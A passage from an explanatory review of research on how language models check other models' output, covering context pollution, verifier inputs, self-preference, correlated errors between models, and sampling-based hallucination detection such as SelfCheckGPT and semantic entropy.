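A long conversation can also contain earlier mistakes, abandoned plans and outdated instructions. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (not the Huang and colleagues Song cites on self-correction) studied the effect of this material in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply with either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

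Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, and sometimes better. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough. Keeping the user's messages but none of the replies lowered quality modestly, and deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. About 36% of the later requests made sense on their own, which helps explain why so much of the history could be removed.

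Huang and colleagues also looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one case, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and then with another, but the model kept a setting from the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations (39.3%). The carryover that matters most for fact-checking occurred in 27 replies, where GPT-5.2 repeated an earlier false claim or treated it as true.

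The researchers tested whether length alone was responsible by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and having GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problem, though a false fact can't carry over from text that no longer contains it. The test also doesn't show that a model is especially influenced by its own words, because the histories in the main comparisons came from the original chatbots.

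None of these models was checking a text, so the study is only indirect evidence about verifiers. But it suggests that a long history often adds little beyond what a short summary would provide, and that the history can introduce false facts. Someone who needs to give a verifier background should probably write a sentence or two instead of pasting in the conversation.

### What to pass to the verifier

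Someone who starts a fresh session still has to decide what to put in it. Each item in the table can help the verifier catch some errors but make others harder to see.

| Item | What it helps detect | What it may introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether a specific statement is true | Agreement with whatever the claim states |
| Source | Contradicted and unsupported claims | The source's own errors, or a mismatch in definitions |
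| Original request | Omissions, ignored instructions, an answer to the wrong question | Attention to instructions over facts, or acceptance of a false premise |
| Generator's reasoning | The step where a calculation or argument fails | The same argument and the same wrong conclusion |
| Earlier verdicts | Points that earlier reviews missed or disputed | Agreement with those verdicts, or criticism of the discussion |

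A verifier can answer a neutral question before seeing the claim, and a separate step can then compare its answer with the claim. For the false date in the Marie Curie example, "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" is better than "Did she win it in 1910?" On the category lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues got 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions when the draft was hidden. They also give examples of ChatGPT agreeing with a stated claim whether or not it was correct.

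The source is the most useful addition when the model may not know the answer, but it has to describe the same thing as the claim. Polat and colleagues found that a simple database check would have flagged 116 band gaps (a property that affects how a material conducts electricity) as wrong. In 107 of these cases, the model had given a correct experimental value, while the database held a calculated one, which tends to be lower. Given the reference value, models corrected 80% to 97% of the errors that the researchers' program flagged. Models might accept a wrong reference just as readily, so it is worth including the source's date, units and definitions.

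Song's results give little support for showing the verifier the original request. One would expect the request to help most with omissions, but in Song's experiment, fresh reviewers who saw it found 13% of the planted omissions, compared with 19% for those who saw only the text. When Song withheld the request from three other models, their F1 changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points. Song didn't test either result for significance. For checking facts, it seems reasonable to leave the request out unless a claim is unclear without it. A separate check makes sense for whether the answer does what the user asked, since only a reviewer who has the request can judge that.

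None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing a verifier the generator's reasoning. The reasoning is useful for finding the faulty line in a calculation. But Huang and colleagues describe a case in which flawed reasoning from earlier replies led a model to conclude that a solvable math problem was impossible. A cautious approach would be to have the verifier work out its own answer first and show it the reasoning only if its answer differs from the generator's.

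Showing the verifier earlier verdicts carries a similar risk. Song describes a pilot in which a "verifier" and a "director" reviewed a "worker" model's output in turn, and the later stages agreed with the conclusions they could see. In the multi-round experiment, the second reviewer in one condition saw questions from the first review and another session's answers to them. In one pilot case, three of its four new findings were criticisms of those answers rather than the text. Telling the reviewer to ignore the exchange reduced false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text.

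Completely hiding the earlier round didn't solve the problem. Reviewers who saw its questions and answers scored 30.3%, while those who repeated the review blind scored 26.3%, partly because they produced more duplicates. If a text needs two reviews, the second reviewer could work without seeing the first one's verdicts, and a person or program could merge the duplicates afterward. This would keep the two judgments separate, but someone would still have to sort through the extra false alarms.

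## When does a second instance repeat the first one's mistakes?

A fresh session removes the conversation from the model's context but leaves its weights unchanged. If a model learned the wrong date for a treaty, a new instance will probably rely on the same wrong date when it checks the text. A user may then take the agreement between generator and verifier as confirmation. A different model has different weights, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. In both cases, the value of the check depends on how often the verifier shares the generator's mistakes.

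### How often a model accepts its own wrong answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open vision-language models. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows. A new instance of the same model then received the image, question and proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

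Medical images seem to be especially hard. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71.0% figure probably doesn't apply to other material.

A verifier could reach such a rate just by being lenient with every model's answers. To test for this, the researchers had each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers from the six, without revealing which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 verdicts. For each verifier, they estimated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of accepting its own wrong answers with the odds of accepting those from other models.

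The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose a verifier accepts 50% of other models' wrong answers, so the odds of acceptance are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. With an odds ratio of 2.32 for its own wrong answers, the odds of accepting those are 2.32, and the probability is 2.32 ÷ 3.32, or 70%. An odds ratio of 8.53 would raise the probability to 90%, not make acceptance 8.53 times as likely.

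| Verifier | Own wrong answers accepted | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 8.53 |

All six odds ratios are significantly above 1, even after adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and for how easily verifiers accept each generator's errors. A verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer when the same model produced it, which Jin and colleagues call own-error dependence.

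In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, but they also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often. Part of own-error dependence therefore seems to be a general tendency to accept one's own answers. The 7.1-point difference between the two gaps is significant on average, but it comes mostly from three models, above all Gemma-4, and was close to zero or negative for the other three.

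The proposed answer may also sway a verifier that can see it. Jin and colleagues checked this by having the models answer the questions again without seeing the proposed answer. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Under stricter rescoring, only 125 of 1,503 new answers (8.3%) were right.

Dhuliawala and colleagues had more success when they hid the draft, but their method also replaced a hard question with easier ones. A model that answers the same question about the same image again doesn't benefit from easier questions.

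This suggests that own-error dependence may arise because a verifier works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches it. It would then accept most of its own wrong answers and reject other models' different wrong answers, even if it couldn't recognize its own work. Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause, but say that a model's answer style or other traits may contribute.

### What happens when the verdict goes back to the generator

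Developers often pass a verifier's verdict back to the generator so that it can revise its answer. Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds, adding the verifier's verdict and explanation to the generator's next prompt. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but accepted by the verifier, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The published feedback prompt includes a request for "a corrected answer" even when the verifier has accepted the previous one, which may have contributed to the decline.

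Their repair, MirageCheck, has the model check one visible difference between two rival answers. It applies only to answers that the ordinary verifier has accepted, and it uses the same model throughout. Suppose the proposed answer to a question about a chest X-ray is "fluid around the left lung":

1. A fresh instance answers the question without seeing the proposed answer. Its answer, say "fluid around the right lung", becomes the rival.
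2. An instance that sees both answers but not the image writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "On which side is there fluid?"
3. Another instance sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. A last instance receives the observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if this is the original answer.

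The strongest competing method has the model describe the relevant evidence before it sees the proposed answer. Compared with that method, Jin and colleagues report a 19.4-point drop in the false acceptance rate in their main results, from 58.9% to 39.5%, but a 14.6-point drop in their abstract. By either count, the repaired verifier still accepts around two in five wrong answers.

A verifier can also lower its false acceptance rate by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a verifier that accepts or rejects everything scores 50%. In the main results, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 57.8% to 61.2%, a small gain for a method that needs about nine requests per answer. In a subset of cases, though, it accepted 55.8% of wrong answers, compared with 76.0%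 for a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts.

MirageCheck stopped the feedback loop from making answers worse, but accuracy stayed at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether any extra information would help, or only information that settles the question. Five models judged statements about which half of an image (left or right, upper or lower) contained a marked region. Their verdicts were correct in 48.3% of attempts with no added fact, 44.3% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57.3% with the coordinate that settled the question. The relevant coordinate clearly helped, but the models still often misjudged the statement when they had it.

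### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above other text that people consider equally good. An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then choose one summary from each of several pairs. The order within a pair affected the choice, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. All three models favored their own summaries.

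GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, the models that became better at it also preferred their own summaries more strongly. When the labels showing who had written each summary were swapped, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary falsely labeled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

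A model may also favor its own text because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and it is low when the model would likely have chosen the same words. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the model had written it. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that chat models predict the next word with unusual certainty when reading their own text.

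Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain why models favor their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other outputs of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate self-preference. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding test but only 1.03 on a test of health advice.

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases in which the judge's own answer was objectively better from cases in which it was worse, and found that much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate. However, when their own answers were wrong, stronger models favored them more than weaker models did, although they were wrong less often. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful self-preference.

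Uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may be unsure of the subject, and might then choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To estimate this effect, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) used judgments in which the judge's own response wasn't an option. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

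This objection applies less to Jin and colleagues' result, because their statistical model allowed for some questions being harder for particular verifiers. The verifiers still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. But this doesn't show that they favored their own writing, because the same result would occur if the generator and verifier had learned the same false information. Rewording a text before checking it might hide the generator's style, but it wouldn't correct that shared error.

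### Are stronger models safer verifiers?

Jin and colleagues used models far weaker than the leading ones, but stronger models may be even more prone to accept their own errors. In Lu and colleagues' tests on math, logic, puzzles and general knowledge, the models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

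Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by its gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family.

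One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. When the same model checks again, it may have few errors left to catch, and it has already missed those that remain.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested how consistently ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, applied a concept when they wrote something and then evaluated it. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solve the new question. The more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after accounting for scores on standard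 tests. This is a correlation across only ten models, and other differences between them might explain it. Still, it is a reason not to treat agreement between a generator and a verifier as evidence that both are right.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for shared mistakes among more than 350 models. For each pair, it measured how often the two models picked the same option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

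| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models trained on separate data would probably agree more often than the random baseline. This agreement is still a problem for verification, because a verifier that picks the same wrong option will accept the error.

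More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On HELM, the regression coefficients imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same calculation gives about 5 points for accuracy, 6.6 for a shared developer and 7.6 for a shared architecture. Two strong models from different companies may therefore still make the same mistakes.

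Models can also be similar for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These shared errors distort evaluation. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models because it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong.

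### How can errors be correlated but barely overlap?

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, seem to have found much less sharing of mistakes. They gave models a research report or the record of a coding session and asked whether the output met a particular requirement. Human annotators had established the right verdict for each of the 2,458 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had balanced accuracies of 91% to 95% on research reports and 85% to 89% on coding. The sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding.

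Kim and colleagues took questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how often the models were wrong on the same cases.

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, including 30 that both get wrong. At least one model is wrong on 170 questions, so the overlap is 30 ÷ 170, or 18%. If the models pick the same wrong option on 18 of those 30 questions, they agree on 60% of their shared errors.

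An 18% overlap can also be well above what unrelated errors would produce. If two models each got 100 of 1,000 items wrong and their errors were unrelated, they would share about 10 errors. Dividing those 10 by the 190 items that at least one model got wrong gives an overlap of 5%. If Peng and colleagues calculated overlap this way, their low figures are compatible with substantial correlation.

The verifiers in their study also differed in strictness. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude and Gemini sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, Claude was strict, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini often accepted partial matches. These differences reduce the overlap between their errors, because a strict verifier's errors are mostly false alarms and a lenient one's are mostly false acceptances.

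Errors that a model makes with high confidence may be shared more widely, even by models with a very different design. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to permitted answers and writes no text. They selected Jev's 84 most confident errors in rating essays, dialogues and chatbot replies on graded scales. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For another model like Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous ratings, because human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors for which there were several raters.

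*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how much such correlation reduces the value of extra verifiers. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

Effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data and found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. A judge from another family therefore adds more than another judge from the same family, but much less than an independent vote.

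### Adding a review by another company's model

Song tested how much a different model helps in finding errors in a whole text. The experiment reused Claude's 30 Korean texts, with their 150 planted errors, from the Cross-Context Review study. The new reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Together with the four earlier Claude conditions, this made ten conditions and 900 review sessions. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and the questionable run from the earlier study.

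| Reviewer | What it saw | All texts (F1) | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session | Text only | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text and request | 32.3% | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

None of the six conditions with another model differed significantly from the fresh Claude session in overall F1. Results varied more by type of text. Claude scored highest on code, but all six conditions with another model outscored all four with Claude on the tutorials. Song suggests that Claude's familiarity with its own programming patterns may help with code, and that another model may bring different expectations to prose.

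Song didn't test these differences for significance. The scoring program may also have scored Claude's English reviews too low, though this would matter less for code, where a matching line number was enough for credit.

A weak reviewer offered no clear benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, while Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the text once in its original session.

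A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its knowledge. Song attributes 187 of the other models' 1,995 false positives (9.4%) to such gaps, based on an unvalidated keyword search. In 136 of these cases, the reviewer wrongly flagged a feature or tool specific to the generator as nonexistent. The same error could easily happen when an older model checks a text about recent events.

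The advantage of a second model is clearer when the two reviews are combined. In the first run, the fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors (37.3%) and GPT-5.4, which also saw only the text, found 64 (42.7%). If the reviews were independent, the share found by at least one of them would be:

0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 0.641, or about 64%

The two reviews found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Independent reviews would share about 24 errors and find about 96 in total. Some of this shortfall would occur even with unrelated models, because obvious errors are easy for every reviewer to find.

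Two fresh Claude reviews together found only 64 errors, or 42.7%. The first found 56 and the second found 8 more, while the GPT-5.4 review found 29 that the first had missed. The mixed pair's 14-point advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but this was one of the more favorable pairings. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

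The mixed pair's advantage might come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, the same number as two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 texts where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference. GPT-5.4 also ran through a coding tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mention the answer key, but this doesn't rule out that it had access to it.

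Tests on other material are inconclusive. On 12 news articles with 43 known errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors over three runs and Claude found 55.8%, but at most about one in six of any reviewer's findings was correct. Song also reanalyzed published results from older models checking 900 responses for errors. Two different models together found only 0.5 percentage points more of the errors than two reviews by the same model, and the uncertainty range included zero.

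To tell whether a reviewer helps because it is capable or because it differs from the generator, a study would need several models that each act as both generator and reviewer. If difference itself matters, adding a Claude review to a GPT-5.4 review should help when GPT-5.4 wrote the text. Jin and colleagues used this kind of design, but only with small models and medical images.

Because the errors were planted, Song's figures may also understate the benefit of using a different model. A second Claude instance might miss more of the errors that Claude makes itself, which would leave more for another model to find.

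## Can several instances catch an error without outside evidence?

Comparing several answers can expose an error even when nobody knows the right answer. When a chatbot gave three different titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's dissertation, at least two of them had to be wrong. A model that has learned a fact well tends to repeat it in every new session, while a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but agreement is harder to interpret because a model can repeat a false answer just as consistently as a true one.

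### Checking sentences against new samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a score for each sentence of a text. Their most accurate version works as follows:

1. The model writes the passage that needs checking.
2. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times, each time in a separate context and with more randomness in its choice of words.
3. For each sentence in the original passage, a model reads each new sample and answers whether the sample supports the sentence.
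4. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The average over the 20 samples is the sentence's score, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

Suppose a biography of Marie Curie mentions a cat named Radium, and only 2 of 20 new biographies support that sentence. The other 18 are marked "No", so the sentence scores 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. But a biography is also marked "No" if it leaves the detail out, so a true but rarely mentioned fact could score just as high.

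Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection with AUC-PR, which summarizes precision and recall over all cutoffs. Random scores would give an AUC-PR equal to the share of sentences that the method is meant to detect.

| What the method had to find | SelfCheckGPT | Random scores |
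|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 93.4% | 73.0% |
| Accurate sentences | 67.1% | 27.0% |
| Seriously wrong sentences, leaving out wholly invented passages | 53.2% | 29.7% |

The first result looks impressive partly because errors were so common. The last row better reflects what a reader of a mostly reliable text needs, and the method was much less accurate there, scoring 53.2%. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised that score to 65.3%.

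Using a newer model as the checker hardly improved the main result. In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same GPT-3 passages with their samples, and it reached 94.1%. They also tried the method on GPT-4o's answers to 998 competition math problems. GPT-4o scored 94.9% at finding wrong answers, but random scores would have reached 86.3% because 861 of the answers were wrong. At finding right answers, it scored only 30.6%, compared with 13.7% for random scores.

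### Grouping answers by meaning

Sampled answers may use different words for the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers to a question and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is:

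Semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. (The main version of the method weights answers by the probabilities the model gave them, but simple counting worked about as well.)

Suppose ten instances answer the question "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" The correct year is 1911.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
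|---|---|---|
| Seven say 1911, two say 1910, one says 1903 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 nats |
| All say 1911 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| All say 1910 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The last two rows have the same score, although one set of answers is right and the other is wrong. The score also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so in the first row it is 0.80 whether the user originally received 1911 or 1910.

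Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues report that entropy calculated after grouping the answers had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy calculated without grouping reached 0.691. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, after showing it alternatives, reached 0.698. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

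The grouping can cause false alarms. When asked about the launch of a British satellite TV service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it isn't suited to errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data. Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that persists however someone phrases the question.

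### Cross-examining the model

A verifier can ask different questions about a claim and look for contradictions, instead of repeating the same question. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an "examiner" instance receives a claim and writes questions about it. The "examinee", an instance of the model that made the claim, answers them. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles.

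In one example, the claim is that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the claim.

With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76% to 84% of false claims on four sets of factual questions. Of the claims it flagged, 82% to 87% were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36% of false claims. These results are for 2023 models, and most newer evidence concerns sampling.

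Cross-examination can reveal errors that sampling misses. A model might give the same false answer in every sample but contradict it when asked about something the answer implies. But sampled answers are independent, while the examinee can see its claim and earlier replies. Seeing them may encourage it to stay consistent, much as Dhuliawala and colleagues' models copied mistakes from drafts they could see.

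Cross-examination also differs from debate, in which two instances defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. A cross-examiner doesn't have to defend an alternative answer, and it acts as the judge.

The method fails when the examinee's false statements fit together. Cohen and colleagues describe a model that claimed an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, but the model's answers were consistent with each other because they describe a cube. The researchers also reviewed 96 examinations by hand. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question incorrectly.

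*Cross-Examiner* (2025) applies a similar technique to a model's explanations. It generates yes-or-no questions and the answers that would be consistent with an explanation, then checks whether the model gives those answers. A false explanation could still pass if the model's answers were consistent with it.

### How well does sampling work on newer models?

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested several detection methods after finding that a common way of grading answers by counting overlapping words often disagreed with human judgment. When a language model graded the answers instead, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.760 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.712 for Mistral 7B. Its scores changed less with the grading method than those of most other methods. But simple rules based on answer length did about as well, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a method measures the model's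 knowledge.

The results for a stronger model are worse. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (*From Tokens to Semantics*, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets, including trivia, financial questions and handwritten bank checks. The AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, so on several datasets it was no better than guessing. Across the models they tested, the samples formed a single group for 39% to 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, which gave those answers a semantic entropy of zero.

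These figures probably understate what Farquhar and colleagues' original method could do. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two amounts that differ by one digit can have very similar embeddings, even though neither implies the other. When Pawar and colleagues used the similarities directly instead of grouping the answers, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.77 on the bank checks and from 0.49 to 0.75 on summaries of financial texts. The samples had evidently varied, but grouping them had hidden the variation. On the reading-comprehension questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.55, so grouping wasn't the only problem.

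Pawar and colleagues also tested methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which can reveal uncertainty even when all the samples agree. No method was best in every test. For GPT-5.4, the highest AUROC on each dataset ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. Most datasets had 200 questions or fewer.

A model's answers can also vary because a question has more than one correct answer. One of their questions asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. High semantic entropy on that question reflects its ambiguity, not fabrication by the model.

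### The cost of asking again

All these methods need much more output than a single review. The figures below are for the original designs.

| Method | New text from the model | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 passages | 20 yes-or-no judgments per sentence |
| Semantic entropy | 10 short answers | Up to 45 pairs of answers to compare |
| Cross-examination | 6 to 7 answers per claim on average | The examiner's questions and decision, all repeated three times for a majority vote |

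The GPT-3 passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one with SelfCheckGPT took 20 new passages and about 160 judgments. Using four new passages instead would reduce the judgments to about 32. In Manakul and colleagues' tests, this lowered the correlation between the method's passage scores and human scores only from 0.78 to 0.76.

Generating the samples for semantic entropy usually takes more compute than comparing them, according to measurements in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026). To reduce sampling, *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes stopping once the entropy estimate is precise enough. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of requests by testing only the key facts in a text.

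Asking the model 20 more times may be worthwhile for an important claim that nobody can easily look up. If a reliable source is available, consulting it is likely to use fewer resources and be more informative.

### Consistency is not truth

These methods are best at revealing guesses, such as an obscure person's birthday or an invented book title, because nothing in particular leads the model to make the same guess twice. They are poor at revealing misconceptions the model learned in training or reasoning mistakes it makes every time.

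Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used trivia and science questions to compare how well methods detect errors that vary across samples and errors that repeat. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and had the same meaning. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since errors that never vary have an entropy of about zero. Asking the same model whether its answer was true did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

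More worryingly, they found that as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining errors. This pattern might help explain the poor results for GPT-5.4, although Pawar and colleagues didn't test this.

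High agreement can still coincide with a high error rate when the questions are hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight sampled answers agreed:

| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 29% | 79.0% |

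*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. Agents that took similar steps on each attempt were more often right overall. But of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently on a hard task, 52 were marked wrong. The researchers defined hard tasks as those that models usually failed, so a high error rate was inevitable, and some of the 52 were marked wrong because of problems with the marking. Still, on these tasks three of the four models did worse when they were consistent than when they weren't.

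Long answers pose a further problem for semantic entropy. Chakrabarti compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that came straight after it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, so the method was less sensitive to them, even though they outnumbered the first claims by nearly four to one.

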